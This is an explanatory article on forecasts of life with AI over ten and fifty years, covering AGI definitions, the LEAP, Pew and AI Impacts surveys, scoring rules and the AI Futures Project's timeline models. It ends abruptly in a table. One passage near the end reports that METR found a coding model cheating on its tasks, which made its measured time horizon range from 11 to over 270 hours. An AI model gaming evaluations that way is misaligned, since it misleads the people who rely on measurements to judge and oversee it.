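# Forecasts of Human Life with AI: The Next Ten Years, the Next Fifty, and Why Forecasters Disagree

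## What is being forecast, and for when

Forecasts of human life with AI are estimates of how people and AI systems will share work, wealth, power and everyday life over the coming decades. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and members of the public all make them, and the practice is nearly as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a coming partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, mostly by hunting for information and plotting graphs.

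He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He took a date from a study group on Air Force research, which had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." Forecasters in 2026 are still trying to estimate when machines will catch up with people.

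### What counts as catching up, and where AI stands

The point at which AI catches up with people is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and the choice can move a forecast by decades. Many recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the US public. Its strict definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues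 (2024) instead asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as wiring a house. Superintelligence is a later stage, at which AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability exists somewhere, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes productivity or jobs. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

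As of December 2026, no system passes LEAP's test. The strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, do long jobs with software tools largely on their own and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May, METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, estimated that the best model could finish tasks a little over three hours long 80% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, Sarma and colleagues listed 37% as the top score early in the year, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Much of the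 survey evidence is older than these results; LEAP's panel gave its latest AGI dates in April and May 2026.

### Five parts of coexistence

Coexistence, meaning how people and AI systems live together, covers work and wealth, safety and control, political power, daily relationships, and the status of AI systems. Researchers mostly forecast these separately, often assuming a particular rate of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys use three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person one day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can, whether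 or not anyone has adopted it.

The most detailed forecasts are about work and wealth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists what share of American adults would be working or looking for work. The share is 62% now, and the median economist expected 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid. On safety and control, LEAP's experts gave a median 10% chance that, if progress is rapid, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The same experts gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

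Among LEAP's experts, 68% expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships with one another over the next twenty years, as do 67% of the public. These percentages are the shares of people who hold that view, not the probability that it will prove true.

The standing of AI systems depends partly on whether any of them become digital minds, meaning AI systems that can have experiences of their own. In the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public guessed what chance AI researchers as a group would give to such systems existing by 2034. The researchers' average guess was about 44% and the public's about 48%, but individual guesses varied widely, with standard deviations of 26 and 29 points. Guesses about other people's opinions are weak evidence on whether AI will have experiences, but the researchers' guesses do suggest that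 they don't think their colleagues have dismissed the idea.

### Why the dates do not match

The near horizon is roughly the next ten years, to about 2036, and the far horizon is the next fifty, to about 2076. Few researchers ask about either date. When a question names a fixed calendar year, everyone answers about the same moment, and a panel can answer the same question again later. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP's members forecast AI's effect on society by 2040. If the question had been about "ten years from now", the target would have moved between the two rounds.

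Forecasts for 2030 to 2040 therefore have to serve for the ten-year horizon, and forecasts for 2050 to 2100 for the fifty-year one. The match is loose, since 2050 is only 24 years away and 2100 is 74. If the question is whether an event will have happened by a given date, the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 at least limit the forecast for 2076. In the rapid scenario, LEAP's experts put the probability of the AI catastrophe described above at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so a consistent forecast for 2076 must be between the two. These limits don't apply to economic growth or employment, which can rise and then fall.

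Grace and colleagues asked half of their survey respondents for the probability that AI would reach a milestone within set intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They gave the other half set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years. For machines outperforming people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years ahead with the first wording and 17 with the second. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers with equal weight.

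### Kinds of forecast

That result is a reason for caution about surveys in general. A survey records what people believe, and a large one also shows how widely they differ, but it can't show that they are right. The results also depend heavily on who replies. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for a questionnaire that took eight hours on average, and their final sample had 121. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. Smaller specialist surveys have a related problem, because people who choose to work on a question tend to take it more seriously than others do. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), for example, included the philosopher David Chalmers and others who have written about AI consciousness.

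Forecasting tournaments also penalise forecasters for being wrong. The organisers write an exact rule for settling each question and score every forecaster when the date arrives. They often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, while one who gave it 80% scores 0.04.

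Under such scoring, the rule for settling a question can matter more than its subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came out in September 2026, but his 2% is still a good forecast under the institute's rule.

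Mayland is a superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from a tournament on world events run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, whose researchers gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year. Good Judgment Inc, a company that hosts open tournaments, has since added top performers of its own. Many of the original group stayed accurate over several years, which is the main reason to think they were skilled and not just lucky. But their records come from geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon, whereas forecasts for 2076 can't be scored until then. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to transformative events decades away. They cite an earlier tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject specialists still disagreed substantially after months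 of structured debate.

Quantitative models calculate a date instead of guessing it directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give it up. One of their methods starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1, estimate how long that quantity takes to double, and extend the curve until it reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. For example, if uplift were 1.5 today and the excess over 1 doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. An advantage of such a model is that anyone can change the doubling time and see how the date changes. Its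 weakness is the difficulty of deciding what level counts as an Automated Coder. Their earlier version extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and they admit it was unclear what task length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

A written scenario tells one possible future as a story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy and wrote two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which the race continues. Many readers took the title as a firm date. The team later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecaster can give 15% to 2027, less to every other year, and still think it 80% likely that AGI arrives after 2027.

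Stories make it easy to see how one development leads to another, but each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have about an 11% chance of all happening. Some scenario writers aim to cover a range of futures rather than describe the most likely one. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each, based mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. The centre wrote them so that officials could test policies against very different futures, and the ten endings are not necessarily equally likely.

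A recommendation written as a scenario is even easier to misread. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by a team that included several of the writers of *AI 2027*, is described by the project as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it looks like a sequel with a later date. In its story, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have come in 2030, so the 2040 date is a goal. Readers can use the scenario to check whether the plan is coherent at each step, but it gives them little reason to think that governments will follow it.

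### Reading the numbers

The median is the middle answer. If five people put the chance of some event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%, the median is 10%, while the average is 27% because one person is nearly certain. Medians keep a few extreme answers from dominating, so they can also hide a worried minority.

For 2045 to 2049, in the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues had a median forecast of 3.5% annual GDP growth, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.0% to 7.0%. The typical economist saw a one in ten chance of growth below 1.0% and a one in ten chance of growth above 7.0%. The range shows the typical economist's uncertainty but leaves out how much the economists disagree with one another. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the individual distributions for the years to 2030, the top of the rapid-scenario range rose from 5.5% to 6.4%.

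A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. The 3.5% figure assumes the rapid scenario, to which economists gave a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast without any assumption was 2.5%.

LEAP's forecast for AGI needs the same care. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that does happen, the expert's middle year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's own heading shortens this to a median forecast of 2050. But that year applies only within the 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is rough, since multiplying two medians need not give the median of everyone's own products.)

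### What a forecast for 2076 rests on

Anyone forecasting wages or politics for 2076 has to make assumptions about the decades before, including when AI will match human workers. If that happens in 2036, people will have lived alongside such systems for forty years by 2076, compared with eleven if it happens in 2065. Forecasters also have to make assumptions about the speed of diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software can spread much faster.

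Forecasts express the risk of catastrophe as a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. A rate of 0.1% a year gives a risk of about 5% over fifty years, and a rate of 1% gives about 40%. Forecasts also depend on who controls the most capable systems, and on how people come to relate to those systems and treat them. Finally, they depend on the strength of lock-in, a state in which an early arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to change later. The weaker the lock-in, the less an accurate forecast for 2036 helps in forecasting 2076, because people will have had forty years to undo what the 2030s produced.

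## What experts and the public expect over twenty years and beyond

A forecast for 2076 depends on many separate quantities, but surveys often ask instead how much AI will change society overall and whether the change will do more good than harm. The most recent answers come from LEAP.

### How LEAP works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* they listed about 4,000 highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of those, 280 had completed at least one survey when the paper came out in November 2025. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues, and the whole expert panel has 339 members. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, it includes 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from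 industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

The organisers plan to run a new survey every month until at least 2028, but the tenth closed in July 2026, thirteen months after the panel began. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. For a quantity such as electricity use, panellists give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasons in writing.

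Part of the pay depends on accuracy, through scoring rules that reward honesty, such as the Brier score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But the method needs an outcome that everyone can check, and there isn't one for an overall verdict on AI. When the organisers asked panellists how large AI's impact would be by 2040, they said they would never settle the question, and instead offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful reasoning.

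Only about 7% of the people on the lists took part, so the panel may have the same self-selection bias as other specialist surveys. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the original lists on observable characteristics, and their main findings did not change. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as how worried a person was about AI before joining.

The first version of the paper gave the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%, but the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would pick the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the best match for events. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick it would answer 23%, and so would someone who sees a 23% chance that the entire panel will. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*.

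The experts' forecasts differ little by profession. The organisers compared the four expert groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant gap in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the idea that economists are the sceptics and AI company staff the enthusiasts. The disagreement is between individuals. For example, a quarter of the experts expect AI-discovered medicines to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%.

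### How large a change by 2040

LEAP's broadest question uses a scale from *On the Edge*, a book by the American forecaster Nate Silver. The Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions by their effect on society, much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. It is roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the impact instead of adding a fixed amount. Panellists choose among six levels:

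- Level 5, technology of the month: a leading brand of windscreen wiper.
- Level 6, technology of the year: the video recorder.
- Level 7, technology of the decade: credit cards and social media.
- Level 8, technology of the century: electricity and the car.
- Level 9, technology of the millennium: agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution.
- Level 10, an event that alters the fate of the planet: the rise of humans.

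Each panellist divides 100% among the levels according to how likely AI is to be at each one at the end of 2040. In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts on average put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. They put the remaining 30% or so on AI mattering no more than credit cards or social media did. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

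This was the first question the organisers had repeated. In the summer of 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, and the public gave it 43%. By the spring of 2026, the experts' figure had risen to 70%. Some panellists had changed in between, so it is safer to compare only those who answered both times. Among them, the expected level (the average of the levels, weighted by probability) rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

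The expected level moved by one point or less for 74% of participants, rose by more than one point for 15%, and fell by more than one point for 11%. The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. Among experts who answered twice, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

The average level on a logarithmic scale is a poor guide to expected impact, because an unlikely high level can account for most of it. Silver's scale doesn't specify how much impact increases from one level to the next. If each level had ten times the impact of the one below, the 11% chance that experts on average give level 10 would account for about 80% of the impact they expect, and the 35% chance they give level 8 would account for less than 3%.

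Some company leaders do think it likely. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". That would put AI above level 9. But the scale measures only size, so someone who expects AI to end poverty and someone who expects it to end civilisation could both choose level 10.

### Good or bad for the United States

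LEAP's organisers asked separately whether the effects of AI would be positive or negative. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters expected slightly less change than the experts but were more often positive about it. The public expected the least change and was the least positive, so its less positive view does not seem to come from expecting more powerful AI than the experts do.

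The same panellists judged how AI would affect people's abilities. About 73% of experts and 49% of the public thought it would make people better at solving problems. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected an improvement, while the public split almost evenly, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. Superforecasters were less pessimistic than experts or the public about people's ability to form relationships, which 51% expected to get worse.

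Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, shows a much wider gap between experts and the public on a similar question. Among AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect over twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults. Of the adults, 35% expected a negative effect, 33% expected about equal good and bad, and 16% were not sure.

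The two surveys' expert figures nearly match, at 56% and 57.5%, but their figures for the public are far apart, at 17% and 42%. This gap does not show that Americans warmed to AI between the surveys, because LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The sample is weighted to resemble the population, but people willing to spend half an hour a month forecasting AI may see it differently from others of the same age and education. Pew's figure is probably the better guide to the opinion of ordinary Americans.

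Pew's results also vary widely by area of life. The table gives the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over twenty years.

| Area | AI experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

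Experts and the public were furthest apart on work and closest on politics. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts. For some occupations, though, experts were more likely to expect losses, including truck drivers (62% of experts, compared with 33% of the public) and lawyers.

The experts were most pessimistic about elections, which 61% expected AI to harm, while 56% expected AI to be good for the US overall. These shares add up to 117%, so if all the experts answered both questions, at least 17% expected both outcomes.

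Other groups of specialists share this worry. Imagining the Digital Future (2024), a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts around the world how AI would affect 25 aspects of life by 2040. More than half expected more negative than positive effects on politics and elections, privacy, wealth inequality, warfare, human rights and civility. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about eleven possible developments over the next thirty years, 86% expressed substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The researchers' concern depends on both how likely they think a development is and how bad they think it would be, so these figures aren't strictly forecasts.

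An overall percentage also depends on who is in the sample. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36% of the female experts did. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. The gap was much smaller among US adults, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting AI to be good for the country.

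### Longer lives, but no more satisfied

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026. Panellists gave numerical estimates of some of AI's potential benefits, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

One question was about US life expectancy, which was 79 years in 2023, the latest figure. This is *period* life expectancy, the average age that newborns would reach if today's death rates at every age never changed. For 2100, the median expert forecast 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a period as long as the one from 2023 to 2100. The slow forecast is a gain of six years, less than half the earlier rise. The rapid forecast is a gain of sixteen years, only slightly more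 than the earlier rise, even though machines surpass the best human researchers by 2030 in that scenario. If the gains came at an even pace, life expectancy in 2076 would be about 83 in the slow scenario and 90 in the rapid one.

The experts' forecasts of US life expectancy in 2100 differ by ten years depending on how fast AI progresses before 2030. The slow scenario describes what AI can do in one particular year, and AI could still catch up over the following seventy years. Presumably the experts take slow progress in the 2020s as evidence of slower progress afterwards, so the gap would then reflect their view of the whole century. In their written reasons, many panellists doubted that all Americans would share in the longer lives, and expected most of the gains to go to people with higher incomes. Others pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer, as evidence that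 the US has room to catch up without any new discovery.

The panel also forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. For 2050, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths a year if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that medicines discovered by AI would be decisive in the near term, because they blamed the continuing deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might help indirectly, by reducing poverty where the deaths are concentrated.

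Forecasters expect little change in how satisfied people are with their lives. Respondents to the Gallup World Poll rate their lives on the Cantril ladder, from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in more than a decade. In most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for 2040 was 5.5 to 5.6, and no median in any scenario was above 6.1.

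The panellists' most common reason was that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the recent inflation had all done little to shift the average, so they didn't expect AI to shift it either. Those who forecast flat or lower scores added that the new wealth would not be widely shared and that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". Only 22% of the experts in Pew's survey thought AI was likely to make people happier, and 35% thought it unlikely. Among US adults, 6% thought it likely.

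The record is reasonable evidence for 2040, but a little over a decade of flat scores is weak evidence for later years such as 2076. The shocks that the panellists mention were also temporary, whereas living sixteen years longer would be a lasting gain. Still, the score might stay flat even if AI improves many lives. The ladder measures people's lives against the best life they can imagine, and they may imagine something better as conditions improve. The score is also a world average. Americans make up about 4% of the world's people, so even if their score rose by a full point, the average would rise by only 0.04.

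Even so, the panel expects people to value AI highly. Panellists forecast how much US chatbot users would need, on average, to give up generative AI for a month. The median answer from experts and superforecasters was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. Some noted that a few heavy users who would ask for very large sums pull that average up, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

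### The long run, as AI researchers judged it in 2023

Twenty years may be too short to include the largest effects. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose machines will one day outperform people at every task and judge the effect on humanity "in the long run", without specifying a date. Each researcher divided 100% among five outcomes. They answered in October 2023, two years before the peer-reviewed article appeared, so their opinions are older than most of the evidence on what current AI systems can do. The median and mean answers come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which covers 2,704 responses.

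| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians, calculated separately for each outcome, add up to 75%. For extremely good outcomes, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean to more than twice the median.

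Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Overall, 64% of the researchers put some probability on both extremes. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the survey, concluded that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare.

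A question that allows only one answer can hide how likely people think very good and very bad outcomes are. Imagine one researcher who is certain that AI will make little difference in the long run and another who gives even odds to human flourishing and human extinction. If Pew asked them about the overall effect, both could reasonably choose "equally positive and negative", yet the second has far more reason to care about what governments and companies do with AI. The problem can arise even when experts seem to agree. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", but that figure doesn't show whether they also saw a serious chance of disaster.

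The 5% figures need some care, because people may write 5% without much thought just to say that a disaster is possible. Higher answers are harder to explain that way, and 38% of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. One in ten put it at 25% or more. Only 15% of those contacted took part in the survey, although most groups replied at similar rates.

Earlier surveys suggest that AI researchers have become less hopeful about AI but not much more fearful of it. Their median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also had a median of 20%. For extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5% in 2016, 2% in the 2019 survey, and 5% in 2022 and 2023. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the 2023 respondents expected human-level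 AI thirteen years sooner than the 2022 respondents did.

The same people often have both hopes and fears about AI, and researchers disagree about whether faster progress would be better. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress than at present, 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose no change. They agreed far more about research on reducing the risks of AI, which 70% thought society should give a higher priority.

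## When AI will match human workers

An error of a few years in the arrival date matters much more for forecasts of 2036 than for forecasts of 2076. If AI that matches human workers arrives in 2028, people will have lived with it for 8 years by 2036 and 48 years by 2076. A delay to 2031 would remove three years from each total, which is a large share of the 8 but a small share of the 48. If it arrives in 2050, people will have lived with it for 26 years by 2076 but not at all by 2036, and if it arrives in 2116, they will not have lived with it by either date. A forecaster therefore needs the arrival date to within a year or two for 2036, while for 2076 it is mostly enough to know whether such AI will arrive by the middle of the century, much later, or never.

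In an early 2026 review of the field, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the largest survey of AI researchers gave 2047 or 2116, depending on the question. These dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance, with a median year of 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the median expert's dates imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, the chance of AGI is below 20% within ten years (by 2036) and between 60% and 80% within fifty (by 2076).

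The panel expects AI to handle long programming jobs much sooner than it expects AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. So the median expert expects AGI about twenty years after AI can do a day's programming. LEAP's strict definition of AGI probably accounts for some of that gap, since weakness in just one occupation is enough to delay the date.

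Forecasts that set a lower standard give earlier dates. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time. This forecast is compatible with LEAP's for 2050, because its standard is far below the 90th-percentile professional in LEAP's definition and applies to single tasks, not whole occupations.

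### One survey, two dates

The largest effect of wording appears within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines could outperform people at every task, and asked 774 when machines could outperform people in every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Taken literally, the two dates make little sense together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. The gap between the dates was more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

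Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations, or assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines.

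Sarma and colleagues take the last view and describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If respondents ignored it, 2116 is partly a forecast of how employers will behave, but nobody has tested whether they did. The 2116 date is therefore poor evidence that machines will need another ninety years to become capable. The 2047 date is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which of two nearly equivalent questions a researcher was asked.

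Respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. The 50% dates had also moved much earlier in a year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 answers are already dated. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them within three years.

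When respondents named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. The AI Futures Project expects jobs in that field to be among the first.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The project's forecasters think that AI will take over programming first and AI research next, and that automated research will then bring everything else forward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this into a calculation. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI passes a series of milestones:

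- **Automated Coder:** AI can take over all of a company's programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

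In the model's first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. People still decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that the forecasters call research taste. AI acquires this skill in the second stage. In the third, automated researchers build better automated researchers, and the pace depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Since August 2026 the model has included training time, because an improvement helps only after a company has trained a new system with it. That change lowers the forecast chance of a very sudden leap.

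The Automated Coder date is the easiest part to check by hand. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, which is an excess of 1 over their normal speed of 1. An Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20, an excess of 19. The excess must double about 4.25 times to grow from 1 to 19. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

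The date depends heavily on uncertain inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it becomes November 2027. With the five-month doubling time and a present speed-up of 1.04, it becomes the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of a range METR had measured, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought its own measurement was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without it. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, though people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

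Lifland and colleagues previously relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, but this measure has become less dependable. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of tasks about 11 hours long if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and half of tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

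### How the dates moved

The project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again within about eighteen months. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI self-improvement was already 2028. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had a later median and suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

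In December 2025 the new model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the project's earlier model. The main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, the revised date for superintelligence was 2034.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasts soon reversed and moved earlier. METR's time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, faster than the five and a half that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about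 six months.

The table shows when each of the two forecasters thought a milestone would have an even chance of having arrived.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
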